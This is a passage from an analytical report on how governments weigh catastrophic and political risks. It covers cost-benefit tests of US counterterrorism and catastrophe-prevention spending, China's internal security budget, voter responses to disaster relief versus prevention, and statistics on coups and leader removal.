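where p is the number of successful attacks expected each year without the new measures, L is the loss from each attack, and R is the share of the risk that the new measures remove. This is the test for neglect given earlier, Δp × L > C, with p × R in place of Δp.

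They count as cost only what American governments added to spending on domestic security and intelligence after 2001, about $75 billion a year in 2010 dollars. They assume that older measures and a more watchful public cut the risk by 50 percent, and that the new spending cut it by another 45 percentage points. They consider this split generous to the new spending. Passengers and crew, for example, stopped both the shoe bomber in 2001 and the underwear bomber in 2009.

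If each attack would cause $100 million of damage, the benefit equals the cost when

p = $75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year.

Mueller and Stewart describe this as the number of attacks the new measures would have to stop, more than four a day. Their own formula implies a lower figure. The measures stop only 45 percent of the 1,667, so the new spending breaks even if it prevents 750 attacks a year, or about two a day. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, draw this distinction correctly. In the later article they assume that the new spending removes 50 percent of the risk, which gives these results:

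| Type of attack | Loss from each | Attacks expected without any measures, at break-even | Attacks the new spending must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 750 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 2.7 years |
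| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 67 years |

There is little evidence of danger on this scale. Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases in the twelve years after 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, killing 19 Americans in total. If each of the 54 plots would otherwise have done as much damage as the Boston bombing, the losses would have averaged $2.25 billion a year, or 3 percent of the added spending.

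Some of the spending may still have been worthwhile. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. Assuming this removed 90 percent of the risk, it would have been worth the money if the country would otherwise have suffered an attack like the one in 2001 once every 60 years. Hardened cockpit doors also appear to be worth what they cost. Air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's programme, appear to add almost no protection. This matches Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's prediction that elected governments will overspend on visible measures against a single tactic. Scanners deal only with hijackings and bombs carried on the body, while FBI agents can pursue any plot.

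The Department of Homeland Security's methods also suggest that it was not weighing costs against benefits. It often scored a possible target out of 80 for vulnerability and consequences and out of 20 for the likelihood of attack, then added the two scores. A vulnerable and important building could therefore rank highly even if nobody would ever attack it, whereas multiplying the scores would have put it last. When government auditors asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every US-bound shipping container, the department replied that the work would burden its resources. Yet the department knew how to assess risk properly when the hazard was shared rather than hostile. A National Research Council committee that reviewed it in 2010 called its methods for natural hazards "near state of the art".

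### Replies to the test

Mueller and Stewart dispute the idea that attacks are rare because security measures work. They say there were few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in force. They also argue that a determined attacker who finds one target guarded can easily choose another. This second argument weakens the case for guards, but it is less convincing against intelligence work, which can stop attackers whichever target they choose.

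Officials sometimes suggest that they have foiled serious plots in secret. A *Washington Post* reporter who kept hearing this asked for examples, even in general terms, and received none. Police agencies usually publicise the plots they stop, so it seems unlikely that officials have secretly foiled many attacks on the scale of the Boston Marathon bombing, though outsiders cannot rule it out.

The test may undervalue deaths from terrorism. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing them at twice the usual figure because people fear them more. This would nearly double the benefit of preventing small shootings, where deaths make up most of the loss. It would matter much less for the 2001 attacks, because only $20 billion of the estimated $200 billion loss is for lives lost and the rest is mostly economic damage. Even if the whole loss from a Boston-sized attack were doubled,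 the new spending would have to prevent 75 such attacks a year to pass the test.

The entire $75 billion a year is worth spending if terrorists would otherwise explode a nuclear bomb in Manhattan every 33 years. Mueller and Stewart find that much the same is true if an attack could provoke another war as expensive as the one in Iraq. They argue that a government with these fears should spend on securing nuclear material, or find ways to restrain its own overreaction. That is a good argument against body scanners, but whether the total is justified still depends on how likely one thinks a nuclear attack is.

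Friedman questions the assumption that governments should value every life equally. He uses a survey about 100 public risks to argue that Americans' priorities reflect judgements about which victims deserve more protection and where the state should intervene, more than mistakes about the size of the risks. If so, a government that spends heavily on counterterrorism may be doing what its citizens want. Mueller and Stewart think officials responsible for public safety should resist public pressure for such spending when the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Better data on attacks will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what governments owe their citizens.

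These replies could all be true even if leaders were not protecting their own jobs. Mueller and Stewart also argue that leaders overestimate the danger to their careers. After a bombing in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen in 1983, President Reagan withdrew the troops and still won re-election the next year. Britain, Canada and Australia spent less than half as much as the United States on homeland security in proportion to their size, without obvious harm to their politicians. But Spain's governing party, which had been ahead in the polls, lost an election three days after the Madrid train bombings of 2004.

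If Mueller and Stewart are right about the politics, American counterterrorism counts against the prediction that leaders put more effort into threats that are more likely to remove them from power, because the effort was large and lasting while the actual risk to leaders was small. A defender of the prediction could reply that leaders respond to the risk they perceive. The journalist James Fallows points out that a politician who supports more security can never be proved wrong, while one who wants less will be blamed for the next attack. This defense saves the prediction but makes it harder to test, because we then need evidence of what leaders believed as well as how often they lost power.

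### The same test for global catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley use the same kind of calculation to argue that the United States spends too little on preventing catastrophes. For the size of the danger they rely largely on the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. Treating these as independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

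1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent.

This risk is about 1.85 percent per decade if it is spread evenly over the century. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years would then be about 1 percent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

These inputs are far less certain than the frequency of terrorist attacks. Ord reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20 percent chance that it ends in an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley also cite an estimate that the yearly risk of nuclear war from crises like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent, which amounts to a 2 to 39 percent chance over a century.

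Shulman and Thornley price lives using the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $11.8 million to save one expected life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021. In their cautious calculation, Shulman and Thornley use $7 million and find that the ten-year package described earlier, which costs less than $400 billion, is worth $646 billion if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

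We can turn this into a break-even test like Mueller and Stewart's. The package pays for itself if it lowers the risk by

0.1 × ($400 billion / $646 billion) ≈ 0.062 percentage points

over the decade. If the total risk is 1.85 percent, the package has to remove only about a thirtieth of it. If the true risk is ten times smaller, the package has to remove a third, which is a much stronger claim about programmes that nobody has tried at this scale. The argument therefore survives considerable scepticism about Ord's figures, but not unlimited scepticism.

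Shulman and Thornley's own best guess is more favourable, with the package lowering the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Using the $11.8 million figure and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is then about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. However, that reduction is more than a quarter of the total risk they estimate for the decade, and they offer little evidence that the package could achieve it.

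The costs they list total about $320 billion over the decade, or $32 billion a year. Roughly $300 billion of this is for biological threats, and at most $10 billion each is for nuclear war and AI, although AI makes up more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates.

Mueller and Stewart criticise officials who imagine the worst outcome and ignore how unlikely it is. This criticism does not apply directly to Shulman and Thornley, who multiply by a probability. But their probability is a judgement, as is Mueller and Stewart's view that nuclear terrorism is very unlikely. Someone who accepted high estimates for every rare disaster would fund both programmes. Trusting only the historical record would mean cutting most counterterrorism spending but still funding preparation for pandemics like COVID-19. The case for pandemic spending is stronger than the case for the rest of the package because it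 can be based on how often pandemics have happened.

The $75 billion a year that the United States added for counterterrorism would have paid for Shulman and Thornley's package almost twice over. If both calculations are roughly right, the government could have made its citizens safer by moving money from counterterrorism to the package. This is evidence that it prioritized poorly between two dangers to the public, but only weak evidence that leaders were protecting themselves, because most people killed by terrorists are not leaders.

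### China's internal security budget

China seems to offer a more direct test. Around 2011, observers noticed that China's official budget for internal security, which covers police, domestic intelligence, courts and paramilitary forces, had overtaken its official defence budget. Many concluded that the Communist Party feared its own people more than any foreign army. Adrian Zenz's *China's Domestic Security Spending* (China Brief, 2018) dates the change to 2010, when internal security cost 552 billion yuan and defence 533 billion. Zenz estimated that internal security spending exceeded defence spending by nearly 19 percent in 2017.

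The total kept growing, but so did everything else the government paid for.

| | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal security spending | 711 billion yuan (about $113 billion) | 1,440 billion yuan (about $214 billion) |
| Share of all government spending | 5.6 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Ministry of Public Security's share of the internal security budget | 50 percent | 57 percent |
| People's Armed Police's share of the internal security budget | 17.5 percent | about 10 percent |
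| Share that local governments pay | 83 percent | 86 percent |

China's spending on internal security doubled in ten years without taking a larger share of the budget. *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity* (Greitens, 2017) found the same for 1992 to 2012, and concluded that the spending was neither unprecedented nor necessarily high by international standards. Shorter periods can give a different impression. According to China Brief, total spending grew 51 percent faster than internal security spending between 2007 and 2012, but internal security spending grew 34 percent faster than total spending between 2013 and 2017.

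Changes in classification affect the later figures. In 2018 China moved firefighting and forestry units of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, into a new Ministry of Emergency Management, whose budget falls outside the internal security total. Adding back the whole ministry would raise the 2022 share to about 5.8 percent, still close to the 2012 share.

Whether internal security spending exceeds defence spending depends on where officials list the armed police. The force cost about 124 billion yuan in 2012. Counting it as defence raises that year's defence spending to 794 billion yuan and lowers internal security spending to 587 billion, which reverses their order. The official defence figure is also too low. ChinaPower (2025), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that leading estimates of actual military spending are 30 to 40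 percent higher. Adding 30 percent would keep defence ahead of internal security in every year up to 2017. This isn't a fair final comparison, since the internal security total also has gaps, but it shows that internal security overtaking defence in the official figures proves little.

Most of China's public security spending goes to the Ministry of Public Security, whose local bureaus both investigate ordinary crimes and suppress protests. The rest pays for courts, prosecutors, the Ministry of Justice, customs officers who pursue smugglers, and the armed police. The total therefore combines spending that helps keep Xi Jinping in office, such as on police who detain dissidents, with spending that does not, such as on courts that settle business disputes.

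Other countries spend heavily on these services too. China Brief estimates that, after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, China spent the equivalent of $349 billion on internal security in 2017, while the United States spent about $165 billion. But China had more than four times as many people, so the United States spent about twice as much per person. Higher spending per person doesn't necessarily mean that a country's leaders are more afraid of revolution.

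In 2012, China's average security spending per person in Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang was 2.8 times that in the rest of the country, and by 2022 it was more than three times. In Xinjiang, home to the Uyghur minority, spending rose by 93 percent in 2017 as the region's new party secretary recruited police and built police stations on a huge scale. An ordinary need for courts and patrols would not explain that increase. Spending in Beijing helps protect the leadership, but spending in Tibet and Xinjiang also serves to hold territory, so the threat it addresses may be to the state as much as to the ruler.

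Local governments pay most of the cost of policing. Their revenues have weakened, and some police bureaus have turned to inflated fines and illegal confiscations. In 2025 national prosecutors began a campaign against policing for profit. Leaders who put internal security before everything else could have paid for more of it from central funds, so local finances do not suggest that the party gives the police whatever they want.

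### What a budget leaves out

The agencies most directly involved in protecting rulers often publish the least about their budgets. China's total excludes the Ministry of State Security, whose budget under Xi is unknown, and the party committees that direct the police. The United States publishes an overall figure for intelligence but does not say how much goes to counterterrorism. A researcher who compares published totals will therefore tend to underestimate regime protection, and the error is probably larger for more secretive countries. Coup-proofing that only reassigns officers would not appear in these totals.

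Governments can also make other people pay for security. Mueller and Stewart estimate three such costs for 2009 that do not appear in the US federal budget: airport delays cost American passengers $10 billion, businesses spent another $10 billion on protection, and security rules reduced economic output and consumer welfare by $30 billion.

Inexpensive prevention is also easy to miss when comparing budgets. Shulman and Thornley recommend raising the budget of the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, to $80 million a year. The United States spent about that much on counterterrorism every four hours in 2017, by the Stimson Center's count. The difference between neglecting the treaty and supporting it generously would be too small to notice in a national budget.

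Large increases can also mislead, because a health budget can grow quickly while a government does almost nothing to make the next pandemic less likely. China's health spending rose by 15.3 percent in 2020 and 17.7 percent in 2022, when it grew faster than any other category, as local governments paid for testing and lockdowns. Both increases came after the virus had begun to spread, and spending fell by over 9 percent in 2024. China now spends more on health than on internal security, but most of the health budget goes to treating patients.

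## Do voters reward prevention? Election data and survey experiments

Elected governments may favour disaster relief over prevention because voters do. Researchers have tested this by comparing election results with what governments spent on disasters, and by asking people in surveys which policies and candidates they would support. American voters seem to reward relief and ignore prevention at elections, but in surveys most Americans say they want prevention first.

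### Disaster spending and county votes

The main evidence from elections is Healy and Malhotra's study of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, which covers nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. For each county and election, they recorded the vote share of the president's party, the damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending over the previous three years.

Every payment in the federal accounts has a code identifying the programme that made it. Healy and Malhotra used these codes to separate relief from preparedness. Relief includes payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness includes flood-control works, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. They left out a fire department grant programme that expanded after the 2001 attacks, because most of its money was for terrorism preparedness.

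Counties that get a lot of relief differ from other counties in ways that also affect how they vote. Healy and Malhotra therefore compare each county with itself at other elections (*county fixed effects*) and remove the effect of anything that influenced voting nationwide in a given year, such as a recession (*year fixed effects*). They also control for damage and for how the president's party did in the county in the previous election. They can then estimate whether the party did better than usual in counties that had received more relief than usual.

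The table shows the estimated effect when spending or damage over the three years rises from $1 to $10 per person. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| What rises from $1 to $10 per person | Change in the vote share of the president's party | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.8 points | +0.3 to +1.2 |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.9 points | +0.5 to +1.3 |
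| Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris | −0.1 points | −0.6 to +0.4 |
| Preparedness | −0.2 points | −0.6 to +0.1 |
| Disaster damage | −0.1 points | −0.4 to +0.1 |

By these estimates, a president's party gains one vote for every $27,000 of relief, but only from money that goes to individuals. This makes short-sightedness a doubtful explanation, because clearing debris helps people as promptly as a cheque does, yet voters don't seem to reward it. Spending in the last year before an election also had about the same effect as spending over three years. Perhaps voters reward what they receive personally. The data can't show whether they would reward preparedness money given to them directly, such as a grant to strengthen a house, because individuals received only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending.

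This is awkward for selectorate theory, which expects leaders who need millions of supporters to win them with public goods.

A weakness of the study is that presidents influence where relief goes. Each extra percentage point that a county gave the president's party at the last election brought it 1.8 percent more relief. Healy and Malhotra control for past votes, but presidents may also favour counties where their support is growing. In that case, some of the votes that seem to reward relief would come from support that was already growing.

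The estimate for damage matters as much as the one for preparedness, because a government that would lose votes after a flood has a reason to build a levee even if voters never notice it. In this study, damage had little effect on votes. In the three years before the 2004 election, damage averaged $116 per person and relief $68. For a county with those averages, the estimates imply that the president's party lost about 0.3 points because of the damage and gained about 1.9 because of the relief. A president who cared only about votes would therefore have had little reason to prevent the disaster.

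### How a dollar of preparedness could save $15

Healy and Malhotra also test whether counties that received more preparedness spending suffered less damage later. A simple comparison would overstate the benefit, because governments tend to build defences after a bad disaster, when damage usually falls anyway. Controlling for earlier damage and relief cuts the estimated effect by about a fifth. With those controls, 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent.

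Damage in the three years before an election averaged $47 billion across the last three elections studied, and preparedness spending over the previous two cycles averaged $670 million. The saving from a 1 percent increase is therefore

0.01 × 0.105 × $47 billion ≈ $49.4 million,

and the cost is 0.01 × $670 million, or $6.7 million. Dividing one by the other gives $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in a single cycle.

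Flood defences last longer than four years, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. With interest at 4 percent a year and wear at 6 percent, each cycle's saving is worth about 1.47 times less than that of the cycle before. The total is

$7.37/1.47 + $7.37/1.47² + $7.37/1.47³ + … ≈ $15.

The standard error of the 0.105 figure alone implies a return of about $3 to $27 per dollar, though even $3 would be a good return. Additional projects would probably return less than past ones if the government had already chosen the most urgent. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, puts expert estimates at $4 to $15 per dollar.

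During these years the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 1 cent before the 2004 election, mainly because relief grew from $5 to $68 per person. Preparedness spending also dropped by two-thirds between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles, apparently because priorities had moved to terrorism. If each dollar of preparedness returned anywhere near $15, the government was neglecting it by the test Δp × L > C. Free riding between countries cannot explain this, so the finding supports the prediction that governments neglect domestic hazards too.

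### How much the missing reward can show

Voters had very little preparedness spending to notice. It came to $1.59 per person over the three years before the 2000 election, and was zero in about two-thirds of the county records.

Healy and Malhotra reject the hypothesis that relief and preparedness have the same effect on votes, but their model compares proportional increases rather than equal dollar amounts. A 1 percent increase in relief cost $122 million over a four-year cycle and won about 4,500 votes nationwide. A 1 percent increase in preparedness cost only about $8 million, so it needed to win about 290 votes nationwide to match relief's votes per dollar. The margin of error for its effect runs from a loss of about 3,400 votes to a gain of about 680. The study therefore can't rule out that a dollar of preparedness earns as many votes as a dollar of relief, although the best estimate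 is that it earns none.

That estimate also depends on one election. Without 2004, the slightly negative effect of preparedness disappears and the estimate is almost exactly zero.

Project Impact, a programme run by the federal disaster agency, FEMA, may be an exception. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought local businesses and community leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, when a Democrat was president, the Democratic vote share rose 1.9 points more in Project Impact counties than elsewhere. FEMA did not choose the communities at random, so other differences may explain the gap. But the grants were modest, and the scheme differed from others in that local people knew about it and took part.

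### Relief, blame and the pandemic vote

The largest electoral reward for disaster relief in this section comes from Germany. The Elbe flooded whole towns in 2002, seven weeks before a federal election that Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had seemed likely to lose. His government sent more than 40,000 soldiers and spent over €7 billion to help the affected areas, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Elections after the flood*. Bechtel and Hainmueller estimate in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* that this raised his party's vote share in those areas by 7 percentage points. About a quarter of that gain (1.75 points) remained in the 2005 election, and none by 2009.

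Bechtel and Hainmueller treat these figures as an upper bound, because the timing was ideal and few governments respond on that scale. They also consider the objection that voters preferred Schröder to his opponent, Edmund Stoiber. That could explain the pattern only if voters in the flooded regions disliked Stoiber's candidacy more than voters elsewhere did. The electoral reward for sending soldiers and cheques disappeared within seven years, which is discouraging for prevention because more than seven years may pass before a new flood wall is tested.

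Researchers disagree about whether voters punish governments for the disaster itself. As Heersink, Peterson and Jenkins recount in *Disasters and Elections* (2017), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that voters punished incumbents for droughts, floods and the 1916 shark attacks off New Jersey. This would give governments some reason to prevent disasters. In *Make it Rain?* (2011), Gasper and Reeves studied county results in elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006. They also found that voters punish incumbents for severe weather damage, but that officials' response afterwards had a much larger effect. If so, leaders can make up for a disaster by responding well to it, which gives them less reason to spend money on prevention.

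Party loyalty complicates all these results. *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections* argues that voters' reactions to a disaster depend on the party of the official in charge.

COVID-19 was a far larger disaster, and in the United States the incumbent did lose votes because of it. In *The COVID-19 pandemic and the 2020 US presidential election* (2021), Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth find that Donald Trump lost more support in counties with more cases. To separate the effect of infections from other differences between counties, they used the share of workers in meat-processing plants, where the virus spread easily. They calculate that Trump would probably have won with 5 percent fewer cases. That figure reflects how close the election was as well as how strongly voters reacted.

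Elsewhere the early response helped incumbents. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol and colleagues, 2021) compared people in western Europe who answered a survey just before their country's lockdown with people who answered just after. The second group was more supportive of the party in power. New Zealand's Labour Party, whose government had kept the virus almost entirely out, won half the vote in October 2020. Three years later, when voters had other complaints, it won only 27 percent.

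A pandemic can therefore help remove a government from office, at least in a close race. The governments that gained support in 2020 did so through visible action during the outbreak. This evidence doesn't show whether voters would have rewarded a government for stockpiling masks in 2015.

### What people say they want

In a survey reported in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million of public money between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness, while the federal government gave it about 3 percent between 1985 and 2010.

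Personal experience of a disaster made almost no difference to the answers. People who had suffered most gave preparedness 0.6 percentage points more than people who had suffered least, well within the margin of error. Official records of damage and injuries in each respondent's county predicted preferences no better. These results count against a simple version of the availability explanation, in which people want protection once they have experienced a disaster. Patience predicted preferences better, though the most patient respondents gave preparedness only about 2 points more than the least patient.

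Bechtel and Mannino then tested whether information would change people's minds. They told a randomly chosen third of respondents that, according to experts, more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 from $100 billion to $7 billion. Respondents who had read nothing about either policy gave preparedness $44.4 million, and those who read the experts' claim gave it $5.25 million more, an increase of 12 percent. Bechtel and Mannino conclude that voters underestimate how well preparation works. But the message also told people what experts favoured, and respondents answered immediately after reading it, so some of the effect may be deference that would soon fade.

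In a second experiment, respondents considered a local dam that would reduce future flood damage by $20 million. Some read that it would cost $14 million, others $8 million or $2 million. Cutting the cost from $14 million to $2 million triples the net saving, but support rose by less than 5 points on a 100-point scale. Most people liked the dam at any of these prices. Their support seems to depend only loosely on costs and benefits, so we should be cautious about treating it as a considered judgement.

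*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, by Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short, makes the strongest case that voters want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. The samples were weighted but not randomly drawn. In 2021, 69 percent said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent said the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

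Respondents appear to have thought about the subject before the survey. When they were asked what came to mind about disaster spending, 30 percent mentioned prevention, nearly as many as mentioned relief, although the survey had not yet brought up prevention. Opposing arguments also changed opinion only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement with putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had read only arguments for it and 0.72 among people who had read both sides. For putting relief first, the corresponding figures were 0.61 and 0.55.

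In the part of the study closest to an election, respondents rated an imaginary governor running for a second term. They saw four versions, which varied whether the governor had increased spending on prevention and whether the governor had increased spending on relief. Respondents were told that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief, almost the opposite of Healy and Malhotra's result.

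Memory of the pandemic may have raised these numbers. Support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, about twice the drop in support for relief, though respondents still clearly put prevention first.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short also found 11 referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve spending on disaster prevention alone. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums proposed by state legislatures. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73 percent, so the safest conclusion is that prevention is about as popular as other things legislatures put to a vote.

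The timing of these votes matters too. In 2006, 64 percent of Californians approved Proposition 1E, which borrowed $4.1 billion for flood control. Two-thirds of voters in Los Angeles County supported it, although most of the work was to be done elsewhere, so they were evidently willing to pay to protect strangers. But experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, and the vote came after Katrina, which supporters cited in their ballot argument. Concern faded quickly even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents ranked repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which explains some of the drop but probably not most of it.

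### Why surveys and elections disagree

The simplest explanation is that voters want prevention but don't know when they are getting it. Respondents in the governor experiment knew how much the governor had spent and on what. Few voters in a real county know that much about a flood-control grant, whereas people who get a relief cheque know about it. Healy and Malhotra checked whether voters noticed larger projects and found no sign that they did, but they had no data on news coverage, and an expensive project can still be obscure. The apparent success of Project Impact fits this explanation.

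Alternatively, people may mean what they say in surveys but vote on other issues. The imaginary governor had no party, no opponent and no record on jobs or crime. A voter might sincerely prefer prevention but always give those concerns more weight. Members of Congress may face something similar. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini find that members whose districts have suffered a hurricane become more likely to support environmental regulation, and then do worse at the next election. This change in support occurs mainly among members with safe seats, who can lose some votes and still win. Climate policy divides Americans by party far more than flood walls do, so the penalty may not apply to other kinds of prevention.

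Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the American public and state legislators. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. After learning what their state spent on each and what past disasters had cost it, people wanted, on average, about six times as much spending on both. The legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but they reported paying less attention to voters' views on preparedness than on relief.

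This mistake could sustain itself. A governor who believes that voters don't care about flood walls won't campaign on them. Voters then don't hear about flood walls or reward them, and the next governor has no reason to think differently. The election results would look as they do now even if most voters would support a candidate who protected them.

Short has told officials that they are wrong to expect voters to punish prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain why it is needed. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters often cannot tell honest spending from dishonest, which suggests that the condition about waste is the hardest to meet. Survey respondents did not find the risk of corruption a very persuasive reason to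 prefer relief. But the survey described the governor's spending as a fact and gave them no particular reason to suspect the governor's motives.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A field experiment could test whether voters fail to reward prevention because they don't know about it or because they don't care. Researchers would find places where an incumbent had recently paid for flood defences, and send letters describing the work to every household in a random half of the voting precincts. A follow-up survey would show whether people remembered the letter, and official results would show how each precinct voted. If the incumbent did better where the letters went, voters wanted prevention but had not known about it. If people remembered the letter but the incumbent did no better, their stated support for prevention does not affect how they vote. Repeating the experiment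 with letters about disaster relief would show whether voters respond differently to prevention.

To test whether politicians misread voters, researchers could give half of a state's legislators, chosen at random, a poll of their own district on disaster spending. If those legislators began to support preparedness and talk about it in campaigns, mistaken beliefs had been holding them back. If nothing changed, they may have had other reasons for preferring relief, such as the cheques they can hand out.

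Surveys would also help, at lower cost. Repeating the governor experiment with party labels, an opponent and a record on the economy would show how much of the 9.9-point gain remains under ordinary political competition. Researchers could also ask residents of counties that had received flood defences whether they knew about them.

Even a weak electoral reward for preparedness could be worth creating. Healy and Malhotra start from an estimate that a quarter of disaster relief in Florida in 2004 was politically motivated. They calculate that a motive one-eighth as strong for preparedness would add about $1 per person to preparedness spending over an election cycle, or $291 million nationwide. At their estimated return, that spending would leave Americans about $4 billion better off.

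## How rulers lose office: cross-country statistics

Voters can remove a ruler only where elections are real. Most dictators lose power in other ways, usually when people who work for them force them out. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008. Roughly two-thirds lost it by non-constitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections and orderly successions. Svolik could establish what happened to 303 of these leaders.

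| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68 percent |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11 percent |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10 percent |
| Assassination | 20 | 7 percent |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5 percent |

Insiders removed about 45 percent of all the dictators in the data. Ordinary citizens removed less than a third as many through uprisings or demands for democracy.

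### How common coups are

Powell and Thyne (2011) published a widely used list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and have kept it up to date. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes*, a dissertation chapter that uses the list, reports 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded, in over 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). The average country therefore had about a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and a 2 percent chance of a successful one. At 2 percent a year, a ruler has an 18 percent chance of falling to a coup within a decade.

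Few countries are close to the average, and eleven account for almost a third of coup attempts. Bolivia has had 11 successful coups, about one every seven years, while Venezuela has had 13 attempts and no successes. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*, an agency report from December 2025, lists ten successful coups in Africa in five years, an average of 3 to 4 percent per country per year. Coups also tend to lead to more coups, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), so a ruler who took power in one has particular reason to fear another.

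The totals depend on what researchers count. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, nearly twice as many as Powell and Thyne. Five extra years can't explain the difference, so the Cline Center must be using a broader definition. Depending on the count, the average yearly chance of losing power to a coup is between 2 and 4 percent. The Cline Center also lists 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The conspiracy figure is probably the least reliable, since governments can conceal plots they have stopped and invent others to justify a purge.

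These rates give a ruler good reason to look for plots early. Once soldiers move openly against a government, they succeed about half the time, and a deposed ruler may be exiled, imprisoned or killed, which a defeated prime minister rarely has to fear. The rates probably also understate the danger to a ruler who takes no precautions, because most of the rulers counted were already guarding against coups.

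A shared danger can cause a coup. In 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew the elected president and blamed him for failing to contain a jihadist insurgency. The violence then grew worse, and on 29 August 2026 soldiers fought Tchiani's forces in the capital for several hours, apparently to remove him. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, argues in *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) that junior officers and frontline soldiers suffer the consequences of a war they cannot influence and eventually turn on the junta. If he is right, the insurgency threatened Tchiani mainly by harming his soldiers. Few diffuse catastrophic risks harm soldiers so heavily.

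### Do disasters remove rulers?

Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, tested how natural disasters affect a leader's chances of staying in office. They used Archigos, a data set on leaders by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, to follow 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004. They matched each year in office to the number of disasters in the country and the number of people killed. An event counts as a disaster if it kills at least ten people, affects at least a hundred, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for foreign help.

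Under selectorate theory, disaster deaths should endanger leaders with large coalitions but not leaders with small ones. A disaster may still cause trouble for an autocrat by crowding angry survivors into camps, where they can organise, and by weakening the police. Within a week of the 2008 cyclone in Burma, the army began dispersing survivors from camps, schools and monasteries.

The statistical model takes a leader's underlying risk of losing office and multiplies it by a factor for each circumstance. For leaders with the smallest coalitions, the estimate for each disaster is 0.0386, so five disasters in a year multiply the risk by

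e<sup>5 × 0.0386</sup> ≈ 1.21,

an increase of about 20 percent. For leaders with the largest coalitions, the estimate is −0.0145, and five disasters lower the risk by about 7 percent. This fits the evidence that voters reward relief. Deaths are measured on a logarithmic scale, with an estimate of 0.0719 in the largest coalitions. If 10,000 people die, the risk is multiplied by

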